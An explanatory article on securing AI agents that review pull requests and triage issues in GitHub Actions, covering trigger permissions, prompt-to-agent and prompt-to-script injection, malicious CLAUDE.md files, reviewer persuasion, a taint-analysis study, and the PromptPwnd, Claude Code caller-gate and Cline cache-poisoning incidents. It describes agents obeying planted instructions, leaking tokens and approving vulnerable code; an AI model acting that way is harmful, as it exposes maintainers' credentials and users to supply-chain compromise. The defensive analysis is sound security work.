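# Secure Designs for AI Agents That Review Pull Requests and Summarise Issues in CI

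## What does an AI agent do inside a CI pipeline, and what can it touch?

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing every change to a piece of software before anyone merges it into the main version. The code host, which stores the project's repository (its files and their history), usually provides the system for doing this. Maintainers attach jobs to events in the repository, such as a new pull request, which proposes a change, or a new issue, which reports a bug or requests something. When an event occurs, the host starts the jobs attached to it. These jobs make up the project's CI pipeline.

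Maintainers now also use the pipeline to run AI agents, which are language models that can use tools such as file search or a command line. These agents review pull requests and leave comments, or label and summarise incoming issues. On a public repository, anybody with an account can write the text the agent reads, and the machine it runs on often holds credentials for the repository. The practice is common. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) gathered 13,392 agentic workflows from GitHub Actions alone in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*. GitHub Actions, which runs 71 million jobs a day according to a GitHub figure cited by Houwing (2026) in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*, is also a good example for learning how the parts fit together.

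### One pull request, start to finish

Suppose a contributor finds that a public library misreads certain dates. She can't write to its repository, so she makes a fork, which is her own copy, fixes the bug there and opens a pull request asking the maintainers to accept the fix. Opening the pull request creates an event, and GitHub looks for workflows triggered by that event. A workflow is a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory that defines one or more jobs. Each job is a series of steps, and each step either runs a script or calls an action, a reusable component that a third party may have written.

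GitHub assigns each job a runner, the machine that executes it. GitHub's own runners are fresh virtual machines. A project can also supply its own runners, but it must then ensure that nothing carries over from one run to the next. Steps within a job share the machine and everything on it. Because separate jobs on GitHub's runners use separate machines, and a workflow can give each job different permissions, it is natural to divide authority between jobs.

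Before a job's first step, GitHub creates the repository token, `GITHUB_TOKEN`, which the job can use to read or change the repository. The token works only on the repository that contains the workflow, and it expires when the job finishes, after six hours at most on a GitHub-hosted runner. The workflow's `permissions` setting determines what the job can do with the token. It lists areas such as `contents` (the code), `issues` and `pull-requests`, and grants read, write or no access to each. Any area missing from the list gets no access (GitHub, 2021).

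Many workflows have no such list, so the repository's default applies. That default is read and write for organisations and repositories created before February 2023, unless the owners have changed it. GitHub makes the token available to every action in the job through a built-in variable, even if the workflow doesn't pass it along, so the `permissions` setting is the main way to limit what an action can do with it.

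The runner can also hold secrets and cached files. Secrets are values, such as a cloud password or the key for publishing a package, that maintainers store with GitHub and a workflow can retrieve by name. The cache holds files that one run saves so that a later run doesn't have to download or rebuild them. It should contain nothing confidential, but a later run restores the files as they are, and GitHub warns that tampered files can lead to code execution in a trusted workflow.

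The job on the date repair starts with the checkout, which copies the code onto the runner. The next step calls an agentic action, a reusable component that starts a language-model agent able to use tools. Well-known examples include `claude-code-action`, `codex-action` and `run-gemini-cli`. The action sends the model the maintainers' instruction to review the change, along with the title, the description and the diff, which shows the lines added and removed. The model outputs a request for a file that calls the repaired function, and the action's software opens the file and returns its text. After a few such rounds, the model produces a review, which the action posts as a comment using the repository token. The token expires when the job ends.

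That is the plan, anyway. With the trigger that most maintainers would reach for first, the comment never appears.

### `pull_request` and `pull_request_target`

The obvious trigger is `pull_request`. It runs the workflow file from the merge commit, which is a trial merge of the contributor's branch into the project's. In a pull request from a fork, a stranger can therefore change both the project's code and the workflow that tests it. GitHub lets this code run but withholds most of what it could abuse. According to GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target*, the job gets a read-only repository token and no other secrets, and GitHub may hold the run until a maintainer approves it.

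A pull request from a branch inside the same repository gets the usual token and secrets because its author already has write access, as the runner vendor RunsOn points out. An administrator can also choose to send write tokens to fork runs, an option that RunsOn says is for private repositories.

The restricted mode is fine for a test suite but not for an AI reviewer. Its read-only token cannot post a comment, and an agent that authenticates to its model provider with a stored key cannot start, because the mode withholds secrets. Maintainers therefore get reviews of their own branches but not of strangers' contributions, which they know least about.

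In 2020, long before agents arrived, GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, because read-only runs made it very difficult to label and comment on pull requests (GitHub, 2021). Under this trigger, the workflow file comes from the original repository's default branch, which normally holds the main version of the code. A checkout step without further settings fetches that same branch. None of the stranger's code runs, so GitHub gives the job secrets and a token with write access.

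The reasoning holds unless the workflow's author overrides the default. The usual mistake is to check out the contributor's branch and then run the project's tests or build, which executes the contributor's code with the repository's own privileges. GitHub and others call this a "pwn request", and GitHub (2026) traces several supply-chain incidents to it. Copying the code onto the runner is harmless until a command executes some of it, and installing dependencies is enough to do that.

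An AI reviewer has to read the new code, so the workflow must fetch it. If the workflow contains only fixed commands, a maintainer can read the file and confirm that none of them executes the fetched code. But an agent with a command line may decide to run the tests, which would execute that code, and the maintainer can't rule this out by reading the workflow file.

Issue automation has no restricted mode. A workflow that starts on a comment runs from the default branch and has access to secrets even when the commenter is a stranger.

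| | `pull_request`, from a fork | `pull_request_target` | `issues` and `issue_comment` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can set it off in a public repository | Anyone | Anyone | Anyone |
| Source of the workflow file | Merge commit, which the contributor controls | Default branch | Default branch |
| Code that a plain checkout fetches | Merge commit | Default branch | Default branch |
| Repository token | Read-only | Can write, within the job's permissions | Can write, within the job's permissions |
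| Other secrets | None | Available | Available |

In 2026 GitHub took several steps to make the privileged triggers harder to misuse. In June it released a version of its checkout action that blocks the common ways of fetching a fork's code under `pull_request_target`. The same month, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), it stopped workflows that outsiders can trigger from writing to the default branch's shared cache. Until then, an outsider who gained influence over an issue-comment workflow could plant files there that a release workflow would later restore.

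The largest change is to the trigger itself. GitHub (2026) introduced event rules, which let an organisation or project list the triggers it permits. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) then announced a default rule for public repositories that have not set their own. From 2 December 2026, a month later than first planned, GitHub would block `pull_request_target` unless the maintainers explicitly allow it. Private repositories are unaffected. A project whose AI reviewer depends on the trigger will presumably allow it, and its workflow will then again run with secrets and a writable token. The checkout rule will not help much in that case, because it does not cover code that an agent fetches with other commands.

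Some maintainers keep their most valuable secrets in an environment, a named deployment target with its own access rules, and admit only the default branch to it. That rule still admits jobs triggered by `pull_request_target`, because GitHub evaluates environment branch rules against the default branch for those jobs (*Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes*, 2025).

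### A script and an agent

Before agents, a workflow might have used a fixed script to add the label "documentation" to any pull request that changed the manual. A stranger controls which files the pull request changes, but the script can only add that label or leave it off. Fixed scripts also have security holes, some serious, but a reviewer can find them by reading the script, because everything it is meant to do is written there.

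An agent runs in a loop. The model receives text and produces either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to open a file or run a command. The surrounding software executes the call and appends the result to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The maintainer writes the task and chooses the tools, but the model determines the sequence of calls at run time, and two runs on the same pull request can differ. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the security design of the company's agent product, concludes that nobody should trust an agent by default once it handles untrusted input.

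What an agent can touch depends first on its tools. Wang and colleagues distinguish agentic actions, which can edit files, run shell commands or call GitHub, from plain wrappers, which send text to a model and return text. The model in a wrapper cannot act, but it can return a bad answer that a later step acts on without checking it.

Access to a command line greatly widens an agent's reach, because everything in a job shares one trust zone unless someone isolates parts of it. According to GitHub, an agent under an attacker's influence could search configuration files, login keys, the memory of running processes and the workflow's logs for credentials. It could then upload what it finds to the web or hide it in a public comment on the project's pages. A tight `permissions` list would not prevent any of this, because it limits only what the repository token can do and does not protect the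 other secrets on the machine.

### Prompt injection

Prompt injection occurs when an agent follows text in the material it is processing as if it were an instruction from its operator. For example, a bug report might describe a crash and then tell the triage agent to give the report top priority. If the agent does so because of that instruction rather than the severity of the crash, the injection has worked. This attack requires no account privileges or malicious code.

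Older software has a good defence against the equivalent attack. When a program looks up a customer's name in a database, it can send the command first, with a placeholder for the name, and then send the name separately. The database parses the command before it handles the name, so nothing a customer types into the name field can change the command.

A language model has no such gap. It receives the operator's instruction, the issue, the contents of files and the results of earlier tool calls as one long sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and runs the same computation over all of them. Developers mark the operator's part with special delimiters and train models to give it more weight. This helps, but unlike the database's rule, which always holds, the model's learned tendency holds more or less often depending on the surrounding wording.

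It would be hard to train a model to ignore everything that looks like a request, because the work is full of legitimate ones. A code comment may say that callers must never pass an empty list, and a good reviewer has to take that into account. A reporter may ask the maintainers to close her issue as a duplicate, and a good summary has to mention that. The agent must understand such sentences without carrying them out. Whether a sentence is an instruction the agent should follow depends on who wrote it and to whom, which is often unclear from the wording.

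Filtering out particular characters doesn't prevent prompt injection, because the attack influences the model through the meaning of the text, whereas classic script injection needs text that is valid code (Wang and colleagues). Their main example, adapted from a workflow in OpenAI's `codex` repository, shows that a vulnerable workflow can look ordinary. The workflow gives the model an instruction to choose labels for an issue and, directly below it in the same field, inserts the title and body that the issue's author wrote.

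### What each task needs

Reviewing a pull request and summarising an issue require quite different access, and summarising requires very little.

| | Pull-request review | Issue summary or labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Material to read | The diff and the surrounding code | Title, body and perhaps comments |
| Product | A judgement on the change | A label or a paragraph |
| Least access for reading | `contents: read`, `pull-requests: read` | `issues: read` |
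| Least access for publishing | `pull-requests: write`, to post a comment | `issues: write`, to set a label or post a comment |
| Secrets | The model provider's key, if it uses one | The model provider's key, if it uses one |
| Unnecessary | Running the code, pushing commits, merging | The code, a checkout, a command line |

An agent reviewing a pull request needs the code around the diff because a two-line change can be correct by itself and wrong for the function that depends on it. It is more debatable whether the agent should also run the code. Running the tests will catch some faults that reading misses, but a separate job can run them under `pull_request`, with no secrets and a read-only token, and the agent can read the results as text. The agent then gets most of the benefit without executing untrusted code in a job that holds a credential.

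The write access that lets an agent comment on pull requests also permits other actions, including approval in some repositories. Workflows could originally approve pull requests and so satisfy a rule requiring an approving review. GitHub added a setting to block this in 2022 but, as Houwing recounts, left approval allowed by default to avoid breaking existing workflows. Maintainers should disable approval if the agent only comments.

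Judgement manipulation is an attack that makes an AI reviewer miss or approve a bad change without misusing any tools. Even permissions that confine the agent perfectly can't prevent it, because the maintainers have allowed the agent to give a judgement. The harm depends on how they use that judgement. A false approval may be enough to get the bad change merged if the agent's approval counts towards merging, but it only results in some lost attention if a person reads the change anyway.

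The only judgement an attacker can corrupt in the issue summariser is the label or summary it produces. The part that reads the issue also doesn't need write permission. In the `codex` example, one job gets a list of labels from the model and a second job applies them, so only the second needs `issues: write`. GitHub's own agent product similarly gives the agent read-only permissions by default and uses a separate job for writing.

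GitHub's defaults match these needs poorly. The summariser needs the least access of any agent in the repository, but GitHub has no restricted mode for the events that trigger it. In a project from before 2023 that never changed its settings, a workflow without a `permissions` list gives this agent a token that can rewrite the code, even though it only needs to add a label.

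## How can a stranger's text end up steering the pipeline?

An attacker can reach an AI agent in a CI pipeline with only text and files, sent through channels that a public project keeps open to everyone. In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) attacked live workflows as an outsider who can open a pull request from a fork, put any files on its branch and comment on issues, but can't push to the main branch, read secrets or use an administrator's account. Wang and colleagues assume nearly the same attacker, and also that nobody has broken into GitHub, the runner, the model provider or a maintainer's account.

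Usually the attacker also starts the agent, because opening an issue or a pull request triggers the workflow. A project can require a maintainer to approve each run, but then contributions wait for a person, which the automation was meant to avoid. Once the maintainer approves, the agent reads the same text with the same credentials, so approval only helps if the maintainer notices the attack. The maintainer may not even see it. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in agentic world* (2026) describes attempts in public repositories where attackers hid injections in HTML comments, which a browser doesn't display but a model reads in the raw text. *Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers attacks with and without a maintainer's involvement and reports that an outsider could hijack 4,174 GitHub workflows.

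An outsider's text can steer the pipeline in four ways. For comparison, the table also includes script injection, which predates AI agents.

| | Where the text enters | Boundary it crosses | What the attacker steers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic script injection | An event field that the workflow pastes into a shell script | Between data and code | The shell |
| Prompt-to-agent | An event field in the agent's prompt | Between material and instruction | The agent's tools |
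| Prompt-to-script | The same field, by way of the model's answer | Between a model's answer and a trusted job's input | A later script |
| Configuration-file injection | An instruction file on the branch under review | Between proposed and accepted project files | The agent's standing instructions |
| Judgement manipulation | The change and whatever its author writes about it | Between the author's claims and the reviewer's findings | The verdict |

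### Script injection before agents

A workflow can insert an event field, such as a pull request's title, into a shell script. GitHub pastes the value into the script before the shell starts. A quotation mark in the right place in the title can end the string meant to hold it, and the shell then runs the rest of the title as a command. GitHub's *Script injections* lists titles, bodies, labels, branch names and email addresses among the fields that can carry such text.

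The standard fix is to put the title into an environment variable and have the script refer to that variable (GitHub). Like a placeholder in a database query, this keeps text in the title from being run as a command.

This fix doesn't help when a model reads the text, because the environment variable carries the title into the prompt unchanged. The security firm Trail of Bits therefore tells reviewers in an audit guide to trace event text through environment variables into the prompt.

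In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that developers shouldn't think of prompt injection as code injection. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that an attacker without those privileges can trick into acting on their behalf. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C doubts that anyone can fully fix a language model. He advises designers to assume the worst case, in which the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. A maintainer can therefore judge the danger better from the agent's tools and credentials than from the wording of any particular attack.

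### The issue labeller: from the issue to the agent

In Wang and colleagues' version of the `codex` labelling workflow, anyone who opens an issue starts the first job, `get-labels`, which calls `codex-action`.

The `allow-users` field controls whose issue may start the agent. According to OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action*, only users with write access can start the action by default. The labeller replaces this default with a wildcard that allows everyone, which is understandable because most people who report bugs to a public project don't have write access to it.

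GitHub replaces `issue.title` and `issue.body` in the `prompt` field with whatever the reporter wrote. The agent then receives the reporter's text in the same prompt as the maintainers' instructions, and may follow it. Wang and colleagues call this route prompt-to-agent. Unlike script injection, it doesn't require valid code.

An older version of OpenAI's documentation for the action also included a sample reviewer that inserts the pull request's title and body directly into the prompt. In the current version, OpenAI advises maintainers to clean such text first and to look for hidden comments.

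How much the attacker gains depends on what the agent can do. In a third party's copy of OpenAI's *Issue Labeler* workflow, the first job can read the code but not change it. An agent that followed an injected instruction there could waste paid model calls or read code that is already public. The most valuable thing it could reach is probably the API key for the model provider, which OpenAI's action tries to protect by removing administrator rights before the agent starts.

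### The issue labeller: from the agent to a script

The action puts the agent's last message in its `final-message` output, which the workflow passes on as the first job's `labels` output. The second job, `apply-labels`, has the `issues: write` permission. It copies the first job's output into an environment variable named `LABELS`, extracts the individual labels and adds them to the issue with GitHub's command-line tool.

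An outsider's issue title or body can therefore influence a command that runs with write access, even though the agent never had that access. Wang and colleagues call this route prompt-to-script. The model writes the string that the script receives, so the attacker has less control over the exact string than in classic script injection, where the attacker writes it directly. But a scan of the issue for shell syntax may find nothing, because the dangerous string doesn't exist until the model produces it.

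The real workflow requires the model to return a list of strings in a fixed format, and the script passes each label as a separate argument, so a label can't turn into a command. The issue number comes from the event, so the model can't choose a different issue. An attacker who completely controls the model's answer can therefore only affect the labels on their own issue.

The format accepts any string as a label. The list of permitted labels appears only in the prompt, alongside the attacker's text. This is harmless if labels only sort issues. However, some projects treat a label as a maintainer's approval for further automation, and an outsider who gets the model to apply that label could pass the check.

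Other workflows let the model choose which issue to label. Google's example for `run-gemini-cli` collected several issues and asked the model to return an issue number with each set of labels. A second job checked the labels but not whether the number belonged to one of those issues, so one malicious issue could change the labels on a different issue or a pull request. Wang and colleagues found that more than 100 workflows had adopted this example or a close variant. Google corrected the example after they reported the flaw.

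GitHub's official template for summarising new issues, `summary.yml`, had a more serious fault. It sent the issue through a plain wrapper to a model that couldn't run anything itself, then pasted the answer between quotation marks in a shell command. A quotation mark in the answer could end the string and expose the rest to the shell, so an outsider could inject shell commands through the model's answer. GitHub fixed the template in late February 2026 by passing the answer through an environment variable, which works here because the shell is the program that needs protecting. Projects that had already copied the file didn't get the fix, and Wang and colleagues found 93 workflows with the old version.

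### How Wang and colleagues counted the exposed workflows

These examples come from a May 2026 study in which Wang and colleagues searched GitHub for prompt-to-agent and prompt-to-script flaws, which they group under the name Agentic Workflow Injection. Their tool, TaintAWI, uses taint analysis, an established way to find injection flaws without running the program. The analyst specifies where an attacker's data enters (sources), where it could do harm (sinks) and which checks block it (sanitisers or guards). The tool marks data from a source as tainted, follows it through the program and reports any path to a sink that no guard blocks.

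The researchers first had to learn what each AI action does with its inputs. They collected 1,035 actions, nearly all from the AI category of GitHub's Marketplace, and 1,033 had metadata they could analyse. A language model classified the actions from their metadata and documentation. Two researchers checked 100 records by hand and agreed with 95.9% of the entries.

Of the 1,033 actions, 160 start an agent and 572 call a model without clear use of tools. The other 301 don't use a language model, despite their category. The researchers found a prompt input in 453 actions and a model-written output in 371. Only 21 actions, or 2%, let maintainers control who may start them.

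TaintAWI's sources are the event fields an outsider can fill: titles and bodies of issues and pull requests, comments, reviews, branch names and commit messages. The complete event record is also a source, since a workflow that inserts it inserts all these fields. The sink for prompt-to-agent flaws is the prompt input of an agentic action. The sink for prompt-to-script flaws is a later operation that uses the model's answer to change something, for example by editing an issue or pushing code.

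An ordinary taint analyser loses the trail at the model, because no line of code copies the issue's text into the answer. TaintAWI continues the trail with a simple rule. If an action's prompt is tainted, everything the model writes in that call is tainted too. In the paper's notation, A is one call of an action, u is one of its prompt inputs, v is one of its outputs, and τ(x) = ⊤ means that x is tainted:

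τ(u) = ⊤, u ∈ Prompt(A), v ∈ Output(A) → τ(v) = ⊤

The rule is deliberately pessimistic because, although a model may well ignore an attacker's sentence and choose the right labels, nobody can establish that by reading the workflow file. Without the rule, TaintAWI would have found only 103 of the 496 cases that the researchers confirmed.

A guard counts if it keeps outsiders from starting the agent. The action may provide it, as `codex-action` does with `allow-users`. The workflow may also check the sender's identity, the author's relationship to the project, a maintainer's approval or a label that only a maintainer can apply. The labeller's `allow-users` field doesn't count because it is set to a wildcard, which disables the guard. A check can also fail because it reads the wrong field. In September, GitHub (2026) corrected its CodeQL scanner to count a check on certain user fields as protection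 only for events that fill in those fields.

Many maintainers add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore any instructions in the issue. This warning may lower an attack's chance of success, but the model reads both as parts of the same text, and nothing outside the model enforces the warning. Wang and colleagues don't count such warnings as protection. TaintAWI looks instead for measures like a caller gate, which blocks outsiders whatever the issue contains.

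### What the count found

The 13,392 workflows came from 10,792 repositories. In 881 workflows, an outsider's text had a path to a sink. Effective guards blocked the path in 362 of these, and in 306 of those 362, the action supplied the only guard. Maintainers had written an effective check in only 56 workflows, which suggests that few maintainers add a guard when the action doesn't provide one.

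TaintAWI flagged the remaining 519 workflows. The researchers reviewed each one by hand, confirming 496 as exploitable under their threat model and rejecting 23, a precision of 95.6%. Others had already reported 153 of the confirmed cases, but the maintainers hadn't fixed them. The other 343 were previously unknown.

Of the 496 cases, 419 have prompt-to-script flaws and 103 have prompt-to-agent flaws, including 26 that have both. The outsider's text comes from an issue's title or body in 429 cases. The attacker could influence a change on GitHub, such as a label or comment, in 391 cases, and 307 cases involve a shell or another tool.

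The plain wrapper `ai-inference` accounts for 393 cases, although only 795 workflows in the collection use it. 5,212 workflows use `claude-code-action`, which can do far more, but it accounts for only 13 cases. Much of the difference is probably because `claude-code-action` has caller controls and `ai-inference` has none, although maintainers also use the two for different jobs. A project that chooses a model without tools to be safer can still be exposed if a later script trusts the model's answer.

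Wang and colleagues also ran four existing scanners on the same workflows. The best found 78 of the 496 cases, and none tracked the text after it entered the prompt. The comparison favours TaintAWI because all 496 cases come from its own reports, so the researchers sampled 400 reports that only the other scanners had produced. They found 13 real flaws that TaintAWI had missed.

The researchers prioritised 187 of the unknown cases for disclosure, all in repositories with at least one star or one successful workflow run. In 102 of these, the project offered no private way to report a vulnerability, so the researchers withheld the details and asked the maintainers to set one up. They formally reported the other 85. Maintainers responded to 26 reports and accepted or fixed 24. OpenAI acknowledged the report on its labeller.

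### What "exploitable" means in this study

A case is confirmed when someone has read the workflow and agreed that an outsider's text could reach the agent's prompt, or pass through the model's answer into a sensitive operation, without an effective guard. A maintainer can fix this design flaw without waiting for an attack.

An attack that looks possible in a workflow file may still fail. The study reports no live attacks on these workflows and doesn't measure how often the models would follow an outsider's text. In live tests by Isbarov and colleagues, most of the newer models ignored instructions in issues and pull-request descriptions. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that missing secrets, a project's own policies or a broken workflow could stop such an attack.

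The criteria for choosing which cases to disclose suggest that many of the workflows are barely used. If the 187 priority cases were all those with a star or a successful run, the remaining 156 unknown cases had neither. Severity also varies a lot. The count includes both workflows in which an outsider might run shell commands and OpenAI's labeller, where the likely result is a wrong label.

*PromptPwnd* is an early report from the security company Aikido on attacks that use a stranger's text to steer a pipeline. Aikido claimed success against four AI tools, but according to *We cannot simulate AI security research*, it demonstrated an attack on only one.

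The count also misses some real exposure. Wang and colleagues advise maintainers to put only the issue's number in the prompt and let the agent fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's text out of the maintainers' instruction, but the model still reads it. TaintAWI wouldn't trace that text because it doesn't arrive in an event field. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists other entry points, including the project's README, comments in source code and the output of commands the agent runs. For example, a tampered test program could print an instruction.

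The collection also covers only part of a fast-growing field. Isbarov and colleagues searched GitHub in September 2026 and found roughly 30,300 workflow files that refer to `claude-code-action`, nearly six times as many as Wang and colleagues collected. Some of the difference may come from how the two groups searched.

### Configuration files from the branch under review

Some files carry more authority with the model than an issue does. Many projects keep an instruction file for coding agents, such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`, that explains the code's organisation, testing and style. According to *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (2026), the agent looks for such files when a session starts and adds their contents to its prompt for the rest of the session.

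Loading an instruction file is useful when the project's own developers wrote it. In a review job, however, the checkout often fetches the merge commit, which includes any instruction file the contributor added or changed. The agent's software then loads that file as guidance from the maintainers before the review begins. `claude-code-action`, for instance, includes the instruction to "always read and follow" `CLAUDE.md`. An outsider who adds a file with the right name can in effect write part of the reviewer's instructions.

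A contributor's file should have no authority in the project until a maintainer merges it, but this instruction file influences the review meant to inform that decision. Earlier attacks on instruction files mostly concerned code editors, where a developer was present and the project had already adopted the file. In CI, the agent works alone and reads a file supplied by the person whose change it is reviewing.

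Training a model to distrust pull-request descriptions doesn't stop an attacker from planting instructions in a configuration file, because the software around the model decides which files to load as guidance. Once the software has loaded the file, the model can only judge the instructions by their content. Isbarov and colleagues tested identical text in both places, and in ten of fourteen comparisons the attack worked from the configuration file but failed from the description.

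The usual defence against malicious pull requests, GitHub's restricted `pull_request` mode, works poorly against instruction files. GitHub designed the mode to contain a stranger's code, but an instruction file can steer any agent that runs in this mode without containing any code, and the agent can then use whatever access the job has. The mode still keeps the repository's secrets from runs triggered by forks, so an outsider who wants the model provider's key needs a workflow that uses `pull_request_target`.

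The maintainers' own prompt can have the same weakness. In OpenAI's current sample reviewer, the job checks out the merge commit and reads the review instructions from a file in that checkout, so a pull request that edits the file changes the instructions for its own review. The sample uses the `pull_request` trigger and the action's default caller gate, which together keep outsiders from exploiting this. Changing the trigger and opening the gate so that outside contributors also get reviews removes both protections.

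Settings files can be even more dangerous, because the agent's software may act on them without involving the model. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes flaws in Claude Code that Check Point Research disclosed in February 2026. A repository could include settings that ran shell commands when the agent started, before it asked the user whether to trust the project. Another setting could send the agent's traffic, including its authentication tokens, to an attacker's server. These flaws are closer to classic code injection than to prompt injection, and Anthropic was able to fix them with ordinary software patches.

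### Persuading the reviewer

Judgement manipulation can also start from a configuration file. Isbarov and colleagues submitted a realistic security module that compared secret tokens in a way that could leak information through how long the comparison took. They added a `CLAUDE.md` that claimed a separate team reviewed such comparisons. Claude found the flaw when the file was absent, but when it was present, Claude treated this claim as a limit on its review, described the comparisons as properly handled and reported only minor matters.

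Ordinary pull-request text can have a similar effect. The test set *SEVRA-BENCH* (2026) pairs vulnerable changes with misleading descriptions, such as an invented expert review, a claim that another AI agent wrote the code, or an appeal to urgency. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) put 33 known vulnerabilities back into software projects and used a language model to write and refine the pull requests. The targets were reviewers based on Claude Code and on CodeRabbit, an AI review service.

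In one of these cases, the description offered a formal proof that nobody could bypass the program's authorisation check, and the reviewer gave the change ten out of ten for security. In another, the description called the safety check that the change removed "security-theater", and the reviewer agreed. Honest text can also influence a reviewer. When an attacker tried to undo a change that its original commit message had labelled a critical security fix, that message made the reviewer more suspicious of the attacker's change.

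A false proof doesn't need to contain any instruction to the model, so a filter that searches for instructions could miss it. Removing every explanation would remove information that a reviewer needs, because the author's description often says what the change is for. The reviewer has to check that description against the code, and the attack works when the model accepts the description without doing so.

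A reviewer that requires evidence may still accept the wrong evidence. In one test, CodeRabbit searched the code for a particular string as proof that a problem was fixed. The attacker put the string in a comment, and CodeRabbit accepted the pull request although no executable code had changed. *Adaptive Code Revision Attacks on AI Pull Request Reviewers* (2026) examines attackers who change the code itself. They use the reviewer's objections to revise it and check after each revision that the vulnerability still works, so a reviewer that posts detailed objections in public helps them.

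Shell-script injection makes a machine run a command, which a maintainer may later find in a log or detect from a changed file. A manipulated review is harder to notice because it may only lack one remark. Isbarov and colleagues could confirm that a token had been stolen by checking the state of the repository. To score missed flaws, they had a second model grade the reviews and then checked its verdicts themselves. They knew what to look for because they had planted the flaws, but a maintainer reading a favourable review doesn't know what it should have mentioned.

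## What happened when such agents were attacked?

Wang and colleagues did not attack any of the workflows they judged exploitable. Most of the public evidence on actual attacks comes from researchers who tricked an agent in a test repository and then told the vendor. Outsiders have tried similar attacks on live projects, but few are known to have succeeded. Only one case is confirmed to have harmed a project's users. In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a popular coding tool, shortly after a researcher had shown that attackers could reach its release credentials through its issue-triage agent. Nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker got in.

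### PromptPwnd, December 2025

In *PromptPwnd*, Aikido demonstrated an attack on the repository of Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent. Google used the agent to sort the project's incoming issues, in a workflow that put each issue's title and body into the prompt. Aikido ran this workflow in a private fork with test credentials. It opened an issue containing a complaint about a login button, followed by text disguised as part of the project's instruction file. The agent followed this text and wrote the Gemini API key and the repository token into the issue. In the real repository, anyone could have read them.

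The job had far more access than it needed to sort issues. Its repository token could write to code, issues and pull requests, and it also had an access token for Google Cloud. The agent's few tools only let it print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Limiting the tools didn't protect the credentials, because the agent could reach them and publish them by editing an issue. Google fixed the workflow within four days of the report.

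Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, also says that at least five Fortune 500 companies were affected, though it doesn't name them. When it tested `claude-code-action` with a setting that lets anyone trigger the action, it could almost always leak a privileged repository token. The attack worked even when the workflow kept the issue out of the prompt and Claude fetched it with a tool. Fetching the text separately, as Wang and colleagues advise, therefore does little to protect a job that still holds such a token.

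### A caller gate that trusted every bot, January 2026

By default, `claude-code-action` starts only for users with write access to the repository. *Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes an exception that let through every GitHub App, the kind of account that bots use, whatever the App's permissions were. Anyone can create an App and use it to open an issue in a public repository that never installed it. Trusting Apps had looked reasonable because administrators usually choose which ones to install.

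A malicious issue could lead the agent in Anthropic's own triage workflow for Claude Code to publish the job's credentials. The attacker could then exchange some of these for a token with write access to the code, issues, pull requests and workflow files. The `claude-code-action` repository ran a similar workflow. An attacker who took over that repository could have changed the action, and with it the pipeline of every project that uses it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026, and Anthropic fixed it four days later.

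RyotaK then reported a second problem, which attackers could exploit without a bot. Anthropic's example workflow for issue triage was set to let any user trigger the agent, and many projects had copied it. The documentation described this setting as risky and advised maintainers to use it only with very limited permissions, such as `issues: write` for a labeller.

RyotaK objects that `issues: write` covers every issue in the repository, including those that maintainers wrote. An attacker who got the triage job's token could wait for a maintainer to ask Claude for help in an issue, then change the text before Claude fetched it. The second workflow would start because a trusted person had called it, and it could gain write access to the code. The caller gate checked who had opened the issue, but nothing checked whether someone else had edited it since.

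Anthropic fixed the flaws in several rounds between February and April, as RyotaK found ways around the earlier fixes. It stopped posting the agent's summary on a public page by default, removed credentials from the environment of programs that Claude starts, restricted the arguments of GitHub's command-line tool and made the action ignore text edited after the trigger. It rated the flaws 7.8 out of 10 on CVSS, a standard severity scale, and paid $3,800 plus a $1,000 bonus. RyotaK, who has reported around 50 ways to bypass Claude Code's permission system, still advises against letting everyone trigger the action.

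### Cline: from a new issue to a release

On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers added a workflow that used `claude-code-action` to respond to new issues. They let anyone start it, inserted the issue's title into the prompt and gave the agent a command line, file editing and web access. The job seemed a low-value target because they had restricted its repository token and the only secret it received directly was the Anthropic API key.

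The security researcher Adnan Khan tested the workflow in a copy of the repository and reported the results in *Clinejection*. An instruction in an issue title was enough to make Claude run his code in every attempt. As Willison (2026) points out, the job had no access to the secrets for publishing releases, which limited the direct damage an injection could do. However, an attacker could get around that limit through the cache.

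Cline published a nightly build of its software from a separate release job on a separate machine. The release job kept its downloaded dependencies in GitHub's cache, which stores each entry under a key. At the time, any job running on the default branch could read and write that branch's entries, even if its workflow file never mentioned caching. The release job calculated its key from the operating system and the list of dependency versions, both public. Whoever controlled the triage job could work out the same key and store altered dependencies under it.

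GitHub doesn't let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, but it discards old entries when the cache gets too large. Khan had already published a tool that exploits this. A change GitHub made in November 2025 sped up the removal, so a single run of the triage job could exploit it within minutes.

At about 2 a.m. UTC, the release job would restore the altered files and run the attacker's code with access to the tokens for publishing to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and to two marketplaces for editor extensions. The nightly tokens could also publish production releases, because the marketplaces tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for its nightly and production versions. (Khan recommends separate names and credentials for the two.) A stranger's issue could therefore lead to a malicious update for millions of developers,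 even though the agent that read it had no permission to publish.

Khan reported all this to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach someone. He got no substantive reply and published on 9 February. The same day, Cline removed its AI workflows and took the cache out of its publishing jobs. It also tried to replace its credentials but deleted the wrong npm token. On 10 February an anonymous person told Khan that they had working credentials for Cline. He passed the message on, and Cline answered that it had revoked every token and found no unauthorised releases.

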